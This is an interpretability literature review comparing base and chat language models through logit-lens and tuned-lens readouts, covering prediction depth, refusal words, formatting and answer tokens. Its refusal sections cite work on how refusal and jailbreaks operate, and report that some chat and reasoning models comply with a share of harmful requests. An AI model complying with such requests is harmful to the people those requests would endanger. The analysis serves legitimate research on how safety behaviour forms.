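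In one of these, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and writes "all my pain is gone" before asking for anything. The researchers applied the logit lens at the word "is", a little over halfway through the network. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe" and "safely". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

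Nine prompts in which the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help gave a similar result. Both models expressed sympathy, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top of the lens's output while they replied. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank near the top while it was processing the user's message, much more than in the base model.

Here "earlier" means earlier in the conversation, at about the same depth in the network. This is consistent with the finding that chat models settle later, because "later" there means deeper in the network at a single position. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a chat model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so post-training can use those positions to prepare the reply. If so, changes in the middle layers should appear at the tokens of the user's message, whereas the replay experiment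 covers the tokens of a continuation.

Another experiment found differences between the two models even when they produced the same text. The researchers told both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly in every trial, but the forbidden concept usually still appeared in the lens's output. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the lens's top five at some point in 93% of the post-trained model's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring, but they haven't shown that the failure itself, and not just the instruction, causes these words to appear.

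The lens can also show a word in the middle layers that isn't an early version of the next token. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to choose between two options, then forced its answer to begin with the one it had rejected. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's middle layers and much less in the base model's. The post-trained model still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases.

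These examples show that post-training changes the contents of the middle layers at particular positions. They come from one developer's models and from small sets of prompts that the researchers designed to provoke a reaction, so they don't indicate how common such differences are in ordinary text.

### How the middle layers can be similar and the settling later

The chat model can settle later than the base model even if their middle layers are similar. A change in the final prediction alone can increase the distance between the chat model's middle-layer predictions and its final one, as in the invented example.

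Rough arithmetic suggests that much of Zhou's result could come from positions where the two models end on different tokens. In the Llama 2 7B pair that Lin and colleagues studied, the base model's first choice differed from the chat model's at about 22% of positions in chat-written answers. If that rate held for the replay experiment, an average gap of 2.5 nats at those positions and none elsewhere would produce the entire matched gap of 0.548 nats. If the chat model also started with the base model's choice at each disagreement and later switched to its own, that would add 0.22 top-token changes per position, close to the extra 0.203 in Zhou's result.

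These numbers come from different models and may agree by chance. But the published averages are compatible with a chat model that settles on most tokens at the same depth as the base model and needs more layers only when it settles on a different token. The gap would then be smaller on text written by the base model if the two models agree more often there.

The two models' middle layers can have a CKA above 0.98 and still differ in ways that later layers use, and the readouts from the Tylenol prompt suggest one such difference. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou found in five pairs that the chat model's late layers favoured its chosen token more strongly when they received the chat model's own earlier activations than when they received the base model's. Part of the late change therefore depends on the chat model's earlier layers. Zhou also notes that the late layers overlap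 with the "refinement" layers that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen described in Llama 2, but those make up more than half of that network, so some overlap was likely anyway.

Two more calculations on the replay data would largely settle the question. The first is to split the positions by whether the base and chat models have the same final top token. If the gap remains where they agree, chat models do use more layers to reach the same predictions. The second is the missing same-layer curve, which would show whether the two models' predictions separate only in the last few layers or much earlier.

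## Where refusals appear in the chat model and not in the base model

Refusals are useful for finding the depth at which the base and chat models' predictions separate. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, using base and chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families. They concluded that base models can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that post-training links the harmful ones to refusal in the middle layers.

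### Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones

Zhou and colleagues took harmful questions from three public test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write 500 harmless ones. They recorded the vector at each prompt's last token in every layer. They trained two simple classifiers on each layer's vectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and tested them on prompts not used in training. One was a linear support vector machine, which separates the groups with a flat boundary, and the other was a small neural network with 100 neurons.

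Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. After it, their accuracy approached 80%, and a few layers later it passed 95%. The results were about the same for base and chat models, so whatever the classifiers detected was there before post-training.

But the classifiers may not have detected harmfulness. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to separate GPT-4's harmless questions from Claude's, and accuracy averaged about 95%, even though the topics were very similar. (Claude's questions were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8.) The harmful questions also had different authors from the harmless ones, so differences in length and phrasing could explain some or all of the main result. A test with random labels revealed another problem. Accuracy should have been about 50%, as it was for plain prompts, but it averaged 66–67% for the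 Mistral and Llama 3 chat models with their templates.

More closely matched prompts make the task harder. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired each of 213 harmful requests with a harmless one that differed only in its sensitive target. At the layer they chose to analyze, linear classifiers separated the two with 82–86% accuracy. That is still far above chance, and the smaller dataset may account for part of the drop from 95%. However, all six models tested were chat models, so the result doesn't show how well classifiers would separate matched prompts in a base model.

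Early layers also contain information about the type of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained linear readouts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recognize ten categories, such as violence and privacy violations, using only harmful prompts. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a readout scores a randomly chosen prompt from the category above one from outside it. The average AUROC was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, and 0.937 at layer 22. Much of the early signal could come from single words, since a prompt about weapons will often contain "gun". This study also did not include a base model for comparison.

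One result in the 2024 study does suggest a difference between base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues used t-SNE, which plots similar vectors close together in two dimensions without using their labels. In most of the chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups from about layer 8 or 9, but in the base models they didn't separate well. A classifier can detect a distinction that accounts for little of the variation between vectors, whereas a t-SNE plot mostly shows larger differences. Post-training may therefore make an existing distinction more prominent, though it's hard to tell from plots by how much.

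### Refusal words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues then decoded the same position with the logit lens. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, the early layers produced meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24, harmless prompts produced words such as "Sure" and "glad", while harmful ones produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The remaining layers turned these into the first token of a reply.

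The paper calls the middle-layer words "emotions", but defines the term by whether a word points to compliance or refusal. Its list of negative words includes "cannot", "dangerous" and "illegal". Common openers such as "I" are listed as neutral, because they can lead to either "I can help" or "I cannot help". The lens may therefore show a leaning towards refusal in the middle layers even when the first token of the reply doesn't.

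The base model, Llama-2-7B, produced format words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt. The Falcon, Llama 3 and Mistral base models produced attempts at an answer, meaningless tokens, or words such as "List" and "Item".

To measure how similar the middle-layer words are across prompts, Zhou and colleagues define Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each of N prompts, they take the K highest-ranked tokens at layer l. They count how many prompts have each token in this list, written f_l(t), and keep the K tokens with the highest counts. The consistency is the average share of prompts in which those tokens appear:

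C_l = (1/K) Σ f_l(t) / N

Suppose K is 2 and there are four harmful prompts. If "sorry" is in the top two for all four prompts and "cannot" is in the top two for three of them, the consistency is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875.

The paper reports values for K = 5 on harmful prompts, at layers 16 to 23 of the smaller models and 21 to 28 of the 13B models. The averages below come from those layer values. (The paper's own averages for the two 13B models, 0.81 for Llama 2 and 0.36 for Vicuna, differ slightly.)

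| Chat model | First to last of the eight layers | Average | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.49 to 0.39 | 0.48 | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.36 to 0.29 | 0.41 | 38.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.49 to 0.26 | 0.34 | 4.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.27 to 0.12 | 0.25 | 11.4% |

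Models with higher consistency tended to answer fewer harmful requests, but the reported correlation of −0.516 isn't statistically significant with only seven models. The consistency measure also doesn't account for what the words mean, so a model that decoded to the same five punctuation marks for every prompt would score 1.

The paper gives no consistency values for base models. It only describes the tokens decoded from their middle layers as less similar. The nearest numerical comparison is between two chat models trained from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. Its own chat version has an average consistency of 0.66, while Vicuna 7B, trained by other developers, averages 0.25. Turning a base model into a chat model evidently isn't enough to make its middle layers decode harmful prompts to the same few words.

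### The template could explain part of the difference

The chat model's prompts used the official chat template. The base model's prompts were plain text ending in a newline, so they all had the same last token. The decoded position therefore followed different text in the two models.

The tokens that a chat template adds after the user's message matter a lot for refusals. According to *COSMIC* (2025), a study of how to find refusal directions in activations, researchers often use these tokens because their vectors contain less about the subject of the request and more about the upcoming reply. After a question and a newline, a base model is likely to predict "Answer", because many documents with questions continue that way.

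So the format words may show only that the base model expected a different kind of document. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on prompts with and without the template, but their published decodings of the base models use only the newline format. Decoding the chat model on those same newline prompts would show whether refusal words still appear in its middle layers. If they did, the template could not be the cause. Decoding the base model after a few example conversations that contain refusals would test whether it too leans towards refusal when the text makes one likely.

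If the difference remained after these tests, it would matter for the question left open by the convergence gap, because the middle layers of the two models would decode to different words well before the final layers, at least on harmful prompts.

### When "sorry" takes the lead

Howard and colleagues tracked the refusal word "sorry" in 17 replies by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which begin "I'm sorry, but I". They replayed each reply and recorded how highly the logit lens ranked the next word at every layer, from 0 to 27. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, but it did in 14 replies at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23.

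They also tracked the word that completes the refusal, which was "cannot" or the beginning of "can't" or "don't". It ranked first in 10 of the 17 replies at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer. The model wrote the replies by always choosing its highest-ranked token, so the word should have ranked first in all 17 at the last layer. The replay apparently didn't reproduce the original calculation exactly, so a difference of one or two replies may not mean much.

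This finding doesn't contradict that of Zhou and colleagues, who saw refusal words halfway through Llama 2. They looked for any of a group of words just before the reply began, while Howard and colleagues looked for the layer where "sorry" ranked first, in a different model. "Sorry" is also the third token of the reply, after "I" and "'m", so its trajectory shows the layer at which it becomes the top prediction for the next word of a refusal already under way.

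The refusal may have been determined much earlier in the text. Howard and colleagues used the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict whether seven chat models would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. But chat models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a readout that detected only harm would also predict refusals well. Howard and colleagues don't claim to have found the layer that causes the refusal.

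It is also unclear whether "sorry" settles at an unusually late layer. Wei and colleagues' early-exit experiments suggest that modern models settle most predictions near the final layer, whatever the word. Finding out would require comparing "sorry" with ordinary words in the same replies. The next section covers a tuned-lens comparison between refusals and answer letters.

Other evidence from chat models suggests that a more general signal forms before the grounds and wording of a refusal. Son and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer, such as those about invented people. For each kind, they subtracted the average vector for matched answerable prompts from the average for refused ones. The two resulting directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to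 0.79. Representations specific to safety policy or to missing knowledge became prominent mainly in the upper layers.

They call this process "commit-then-specify". The evidence supports "specify" better than "commit". Two directions can be most alike at a layer because both reflect something unusual about the prompt, and later layers could still produce an answer instead of a refusal.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar order in the 42-layer chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Intervening at layer 20 gave the clearest separation between two types of refusal. Removing a set of safety-related features at layer 31 changed the wording from first-person refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Because this experiment changed the activations, while the logit lens only decodes them, it is better evidence that late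 layers affect how the model phrases a refusal.

### An opening word is not yet a refusal

A refusal may not contain "sorry". In an abstention, for example, a model says that it doesn't know. Kazei (2026) studied abstentions in a single-author preprint, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, by giving Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and comparing its 147 abstentions with its 402 wrong answers. At each layer, a linear classifier was used to predict from the vector at the last prompt token whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily with depth and was highest at the last layer, 28. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy peaked at layer 19 of 26.

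Kazei then decoded the classifier's direction at the last layer. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all the abstentions began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so at that depth the classifier was largely detecting the next word. The classifier's accuracy measures something different from the trajectory of "sorry". The classifier can use a different direction at each layer, so its accuracy doesn't show at which layer "As" would overtake the alternatives under the logit lens.

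To test whether the opener leads to an abstention, Kazei added the direction to the vector at the last prompt token for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a strength of 0.9 times the vector's usual length, 97% of the replies began with an abstention opener, but only 30% turned into abstentions, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to write the opener, without changing any activations, gave about the same result. The direction therefore controls how the reply starts much more reliably than whether it abstains.

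A feature's association with refusal words doesn't mean the model will write them. Kazei found that a feature associated with "Sorry" and "Oops" was active in 97% of the abstentions, but those words never appeared in the replies, even when the feature's direction was added to the activations. The features came from a dictionary trained on the base model, so the base model has a direction of this kind, but Kazei didn't test whether the questions activate it there.

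Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their answer, give an even clearer example of an opening word that doesn't determine whether the model refuses. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They used the logit lens to track "I" and "Sorry", which often begin refusals, and "Okay" and "Alright", which usually begin a chain of thought.

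In the deep layers of the reasoning models, the refusal openers lost rank while "Okay" and "Alright" became the top-ranked tokens. In the second-to-last of 32 layers, "Okay" had a probability of 0.64 and "Alright" 0.21. In the last layer, their probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, leaving almost nothing for "I". This happened whether the model later refused or gave harmful instructions.

Yang and colleagues describe this as suppression of refusal. It could also be a habit of starting every chain of thought the same way, with any refusal coming later. Their measure of refusal strength, which averages over the layers, supports both readings. On harmful prompts, the reasoning model's score stayed close to the ordinary chat model's during the request and dropped at the first token of the reply. But the 8B Llama-based model's score also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, where there was nothing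 to refuse.

The first token can still affect whether the model complies with a harmful request. When Yang and colleagues made that model begin with the single word "Safety", the share of harmful requests it complied with fell from 37% to 4%. In the 7B Qwen-based model, it fell from 49% to 20%. These results don't show that the rank of "Sorry" at the first token predicts the outcome, since that rank fell even in replies that eventually refused.

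### A withheld word before and after preference tuning

Yang and colleagues had no base models, and neither did the studies of "sorry" and "As". In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after training, but they studied a word the model learned to avoid rather than a refusal. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the 24-layer GPT-2 medium to favor ordinary continuations over toxic ones. DPO raises the probability of preferred text relative to rejected text. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

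Lee and colleagues then picked 295 prompts after which the original model predicted a particular swear word, and averaged the word's logit-lens probability at each layer of both models. The largest increases all came from the layers' MLPs. After DPO, the model raised the word's probability far less. Both models received the same prompts without a chat template, so the difference must come from the weights. However, because the prompts were chosen for the original model's prediction of the word, almost any further training would probably have lowered its average probability somewhat.

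The more interesting result is how the change came about. An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each of its neurons:

MLP output = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = σ(x · k_i)

Here x is the vector entering the MLP, k_i is the neuron's key, v_i is the vector the neuron adds, and σ is the activation function. The neuron contributes strongly when x points in the direction of k_i. Lee and colleagues found several neurons whose v_i promotes toxic words. The examples they list are in layers 12 to 19.

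DPO barely changed these neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The toxic neurons added less of v_i because many tiny changes in earlier layers moved x away from their keys, which made m_i smaller. Most of these changes were in neurons that are normally inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons a slightly negative m_i instead of zero, so moving their v_i one way pushes x slightly the other way, and these pushes add up over many neurons.

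Multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, about its level before training. The trained model could still produce toxic text, but it ordinarily no longer activated the neurons that produced it.

A token trajectory would show this divergence at the layers that used to promote the swear word, although much of the change that prevents the word is in earlier layers. The same could be true of "sorry" at layer 22. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes across layers because it penalizes moving far from the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty and might make larger changes in fewer layers.

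### Three depths to keep apart

A model can represent a request as harmful, become more likely to refuse it, and determine the wording of the refusal at three different depths. The table gives each depth as a fraction of the network's total depth, where the studies provide enough information.

| What the researchers measured | Depth | Base model tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless prompt (Zhou and colleagues) | First few layers | Yes |
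| Category of harm (Howard and colleagues) | From the first layer | No |
| Directions for two kinds of refusal most alike (Son and colleagues) | 25–50% | No |
| Refusal words among the decoded tokens (Zhou and colleagues) | 50–75% | Yes, but without the template |
| "Sorry" ranks first (Howard and colleagues) | 82–86% | No |
| Upcoming "As" abstention easiest to predict (Kazei) | 73–100% | No |

These rows come from different models, positions and methods, so they don't trace one refusal through one network. Only the classifier result compares base and chat models on similar inputs, and both models behave alike in that test. If the models differ in the middle layers, the difference is most likely in how strongly they lean towards refusal, but the evidence so far doesn't separate this from the effect of the template.

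The comparison is missing for the choice of words, but researchers could easily run it by replaying the same 17 refusals through the released Qwen2.5-7B base model. If the base model also ranked "sorry" first at layer 22 or 23 after "I'm", the late layers would reflect how this model family selects words in general. The first token of the reply is more informative because the base model has no apology to continue there. If its trajectory at that token stayed close to the chat model's until the last few layers, the two models would differ mainly in how they begin the reply. An earlier separation would support the claim that post-training shifts the middle layers towards refusal.

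## Style, formatting and answer tokens

Refusals are a minority of what a chat model writes. A typical reply has an opener, ordinary sentences, some formatting, the facts the user asked for and a token that ends the turn. A difference between the base and chat models' final predictions can be traced back through the layers only on tokens where those predictions differ. Where both models end with the same prediction, one may still reach it at a later layer than the other.

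### Which tokens change at the output

Lin and colleagues sorted tokens using the replay described earlier, in which the base model reads the chat model's answer and ranks every candidate for the next token. The chat model's token has a "base rank", its place in that ranking, which puts it in one of three classes:

- Unshifted: the token ranks first in the base model too.
- Marginal: it ranks second or third.
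- Shifted: it ranks fourth or lower.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" (2023) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and with Vicuna, and Mistral with its instruction-tuned version. Similar words appeared in all three pairs among the shifted tokens, which are those the tuned model chose but the base model ranked below its top three.

Many of these words open a reply ("Thank", "Hello", "Great" as in "Great question") or introduce a list ("Here" as in "Here are some", or the number 1). Others add a caution ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", begins a closing reminder. The words that state facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model also ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first, as it did the breed's weight and length.

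In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same classes to models trained on reasoning problems, which the researchers had built from programming contests. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In their version of GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

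| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The first two rows look alike but measure different things. Zhang and colleagues call their starting models "base" models, although these had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning. Their figures therefore show the effect of further training on a model that already writes like an assistant.

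The difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO is also partly due to the amount of training. The supervised run lasted about 1,500 steps, while GRPO ran for 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. The methods themselves probably account for some of the difference, since supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text it didn't write. These runs can't show how much.

After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid". After GRPO, they included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". According to Zhang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning taught the models much of the training data's style, while GRPO made targeted changes to their reasoning. The word lists only weakly support this. "Algorithm" could easily belong with the reasoning words, and because only 0.2% of positions shifted after GRPO, its list is based on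 few cases.

The Qwen team's *Sparse but Critical*, which does start from a true base model, also found few changes after reinforcement learning on maths problems. Numerals, operators and the structural parts of formulas were most common where the two models nearly agreed. The tokens where they differed included many function words, terms used in reasoning and some fragments of equations.

But the same word can belong to both groups. "The" was one of the most frequent words at positions with high divergence simply because it is frequent everywhere. At most of its occurrences, the models hardly differed. A list of frequently shifted words is therefore a poor guide to which words tend to shift. To find those, researchers need to divide each word's shifted occurrences by its total occurrences.

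The Qwen team's percentages aren't comparable with those in the table either, because the divergence between two distributions can be large when the top token stays the same and small when it changes. Suppose the base model gives "The" its highest probability, 0.25, and the chat model gives it 0.99. Lin and colleagues would call the token unshifted. Yet if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the JS divergence is about 0.35, well above the Qwen team's threshold of 0.1 for high divergence. Conversely, if two tokens' probabilities change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, Lin and colleagues would call the new top token marginal, although the JS divergence is only 0.0002.

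Formatting also differs between base and chat models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a response from its Markdown alone, meaning symbols such as asterisks for bold and number signs for headings. The classifiers did well on chat models, which each have their own formatting habits, but were close to the 25% chance level on base models. The paper attributes the near-chance result to base models mostly writing plain text. It didn't replay one model's text through another, so its results don't show how highly a base model would rank the asterisks where its chat version writes them.

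It takes little to change a base model's style. When Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three example answers written in an assistant's style, the models could match or surpass some of their chat versions in the tests. In Fei and colleagues' method, a small chat model supplies words such as "Sure" wherever a larger base model's top prediction has a low probability, and the base model writes the rest. On open-ended questions, the top three predictions of the 7B Llama 2 chat model included the 70B chat model's token about 70% of the time at positions where the 70B base and chat models disagreed strongly.

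The 7B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so choosing many of these style tokens evidently doesn't require 80 layers. We can't infer from this which layers the 70B model uses to choose them.

### Function words, content words and facts

The best measurements of how prediction depth varies by type of word come from base models. Gupta and colleagues gave four of them unfinished Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" ranked first by around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also did so early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

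The early figure for "the" needs careful interpretation because, as described above, the tuned lens tends to rank common words first in early layers. If it often ranks "the" first at layer 5, it will be right whenever the model's final prediction is "the". In Pythia 6.9B, when one of the ten most common tokens ranked first at the first layer, a different token had replaced it by the final layer about 80% of the time.

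Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each token rose to a given rank, and found the same order of word types. This rules out some temporary early leads, but a default guess of "the" that holds from the first layer to the last would still count as early. A better test would take the passages where "the" leads at layer 5 and count how often "the" is also the final prediction.

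Factual answers became the top-ranked prediction at later layers than function words did. The researchers used questions whose answers had one, two or three tokens, and counted only those that the models answered correctly. One-token answers first ranked top around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both models.

In longer answers, later tokens became the top prediction at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, this happened around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. In an answer such as "New York City", the words already written leave fewer plausible continuations. The same noun can therefore become the top prediction at an earlier or later layer depending on what comes before it.

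We can't tell from these results at what depth post-training changes a token. Facts settle late in base models, but they are mostly unshifted in chat models, so there is usually no output difference to locate. "However" and "Great" often shift, but they are neither determiners nor nouns, and the Wikipedia passages contain few sentences like those that open a chat reply. Zhou's averages over six pairs don't separate token types either, so openers, formatting, content words or a mixture could produce the same delay.

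### Answer letters

Multiple-choice answers are easy to follow through the layers because the model only has to choose one letter from a short list. Given four worked examples, Gupta and colleagues' base models ranked the permitted answers highest in the first half of the network, and the later layers then chose among them. In Pythia 6.9B, the leading letter kept changing, though the middle layers somewhat favored A. When the task was to label a review, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

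In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured this in two chat models. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the tuned lens's probability for the correct letter, the average for the incorrect letters, and the probability of a token that often begins a refusal, such as "I".

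The correct letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through its 32 layers. In Qwen3-8B, it jumped between layers 22 and 25, roughly 61% to 69% of the way through. The timing was about the same whether or not the model tended to refuse an open-ended version of the question. The refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer.

When the same questions had no answer options, the refusal token rose gradually from around layer 11, and rose further for questions that the models often refused. But this is an average, so it could hide sudden jumps at different layers for different questions.

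The tuned lens could also contribute to the difference. Epifantsev and colleagues trained one lens on the multiple-choice prompts and another on the open-ended ones. The model predicted a letter at the end of almost every multiple-choice prompt, so that lens could learn to raise the probability of all four letters and lower that of the refusal token "I" at every layer, whatever the question. A near-zero probability for "I" is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers do not lean towards refusal.

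The jump in the correct letter is harder to explain this way. A lens that adds the same amount to A, B, C and D for every question can't favour the right one. To favour it, the lens must use information in the vector, although it could still detect the answer before the model uses that information to choose.

Neither study compares a base model with its chat version. Llama 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, and both studies found important steps near the middle of the network. But their questions and lenses differ, and only the base model's prompts included worked examples. The obvious next step is to give Llama-3.1-8B and its base model identical prompts with examples and see whether the correct letter rises at the same layers in both.

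Tool names allow a more direct comparison of base and chat models, without a lens. An AI agent chooses a software tool by writing its name, such as "get_weather", in a structured command. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors at the last prompt token over a few requests for each tool. They then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average most similar to that request's vector.

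At the middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when used on its chat version, and vice versa. But the Gemma and Llama base models often failed to write the right command. Supplying the start of the command didn't fix this for Gemma, while the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote commands well with or without this help.

The base models may already represent the tool, with post-training improving how they turn it into output, or the vectors may only represent the request's topic. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well, and a request about rain resembles other requests about weather. The result shows that the middle layers of the two models represent the requests in similar ways, but not that the base model has chosen a tool.

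### Formatting and the end of the turn

No study found for this report compares a base and a chat model layer by layer on list markers, Markdown, end-of-turn tokens or assistant openers. The closest evidence on openers is the study of reasoning models in the previous section, where "Okay" and "Alright" dominated in the deep layers, but it included no base models.

Formatting may not settle early just because punctuation does. Gupta and colleagues took their passages from single-line paragraphs of Wikipedia, which provide little evidence about a line break followed by a number or a dash. An asterisk that starts bold text also differs from a full stop because it appears where a base model would probably write the next word, so the model has to either format that word or write it without formatting.

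The first marker in a list probably matters more than the rest. In the replay experiments, the base model agreed with the chat model more as the answer went on. Once the text contains a first numbered item, a base model should easily predict the number 2. Averaging over all list markers could therefore hide a large difference at the first one.

Base models often have no training on the end-of-turn token, so its row in the base model's unembedding may be almost meaningless. The logit lens would then rank the token low at every layer, even if the base model's vectors clearly encoded that the answer was complete. The base and chat models would appear to diverge from the first layer, when the difference might lie entirely in the unembedding.

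To avoid this, researchers could decode both models' vectors with the chat model's normalization and unembedding. They should also track the end-of-document token, which base models commonly learn in pretraining. If that token rises in the base model at the same layers where the end-of-turn token rises in the chat model, both models may be detecting that the text is finished but predicting different tokens to mark it.

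Evidence from model outputs suggests that fine-tuning changes how responses end. *Sparse but Critical* finds that divergence rises slightly near the end of a response, which the Qwen team connects with answer formatting and stopping. In Fei and colleagues' method, the small chat model also determines when the response stops. Neither result shows which layers are involved. Zhou examined formatting by exchanging late layers between models. The next section covers that experiment.

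### A short reply, token by token

Suppose a user asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and it replies "Great question! The capital is **Canberra**." The double asterisks are Markdown for bold. Suppose also that the tokenizer splits the name into "Can" and "berra", and that the base and chat models both have 32 layers.

The reply is invented, and the table contains predictions. The layer numbers are averages from the base models that Gupta and colleagues studied, and no one has measured them for this reply or for a chat model.

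| Token | Type | Final outputs of base and chat | Expected depth | Basis for the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | Opener | Different | Unknown, probably late in the chat model | Inferred |
| "question" | Rest of the opener | Same | Earlier than "Great" | Inferred |
| "!" | Punctuation | Probably the same | Early | Measured in base models |
| "The" | Function word | Probably the same | Around layer 5 | Measured in base models |
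| "capital" | Content word | Same | Around layer 20 | Measured in base models |
| "is" | Common verb | Same | Early | Inferred from its frequency |
| Opening asterisks | Formatting | Different | Unknown | No measurement |
| "Can" | Start of the fact | Same | Around layer 25 | Measured in base models |
| "berra" | Rest of the fact | Same | Earlier than "Can" | Measured in base models |
| Closing asterisks | Formatting | Same | Earlier than the opening ones | Inferred |
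| "." | Punctuation | Same | Early | Measured in base models |
| End-of-turn token | End of the reply | Different | Unknown | No measurement |

Only three of the twelve tokens are likely to differ clearly at the output, the same three whose depth is listed as unknown. "Great" probably settles late in the chat model, since Zhou found that chat models settle later on average and disagreements could account for much of that delay. But this is a guess about one type of token based on an average over all types.

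A good first experiment would be to run both models on the same text and, at the position after "is", track the opening asterisks and the first token of "Canberra" through the layers. If "Canberra" leads in the middle layers of both models and the asterisks overtake it only near the end of the chat model, the chat model adds the formatting late to an answer that both models already have. If the asterisks already lead halfway through the chat model, post-training has changed the prediction at that position in much earlier layers.

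## What the readouts cannot show, and tests that go further

Suppose someone runs the "Canberra" experiment and finds that the asterisks become the top prediction only in the last three layers of the chat model. The readout shows only where the difference from the base model turns into a prediction. The weights responsible for that difference could be in any layer up to that point, so the result doesn't establish that post-training taught the last three layers to write bold text.

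### A late difference with an early cause

Suppose a hypothetical base model and its chat version each have 32 layers, and their weights differ only in layer 10. In both models, layer 28 raises the logit of "Sorry" by 3 whenever the residual stream contains a direction that roughly means the speaker is about to decline. The base model learned this from dialogue in its pretraining text. Post-training changed layer 10 so that it adds this direction after a harmful request. The unembedding gives the direction no weight.

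The logit lens would show nearly the same predictions for both models up to layer 27, and then "Sorry" would rise sharply at layer 28 only in the chat model. A researcher would place the divergence at layer 28, even though the two models have identical weights there. A Jacobian lens might show "Sorry" from layer 10 onward, because it includes what later layers do with the direction, but it wouldn't show which layer's weights had changed.

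Lee and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 medium, where preference training made a swear word less likely at layers whose weights had barely changed. No decoder can rule this out, because decoding doesn't change the network. To find the cause, researchers have to change part of a model and see whether the prediction changes too. Base and chat pairs suit this well because researchers can put any layer of one model into the other.

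### Exchanging MLPs between the models

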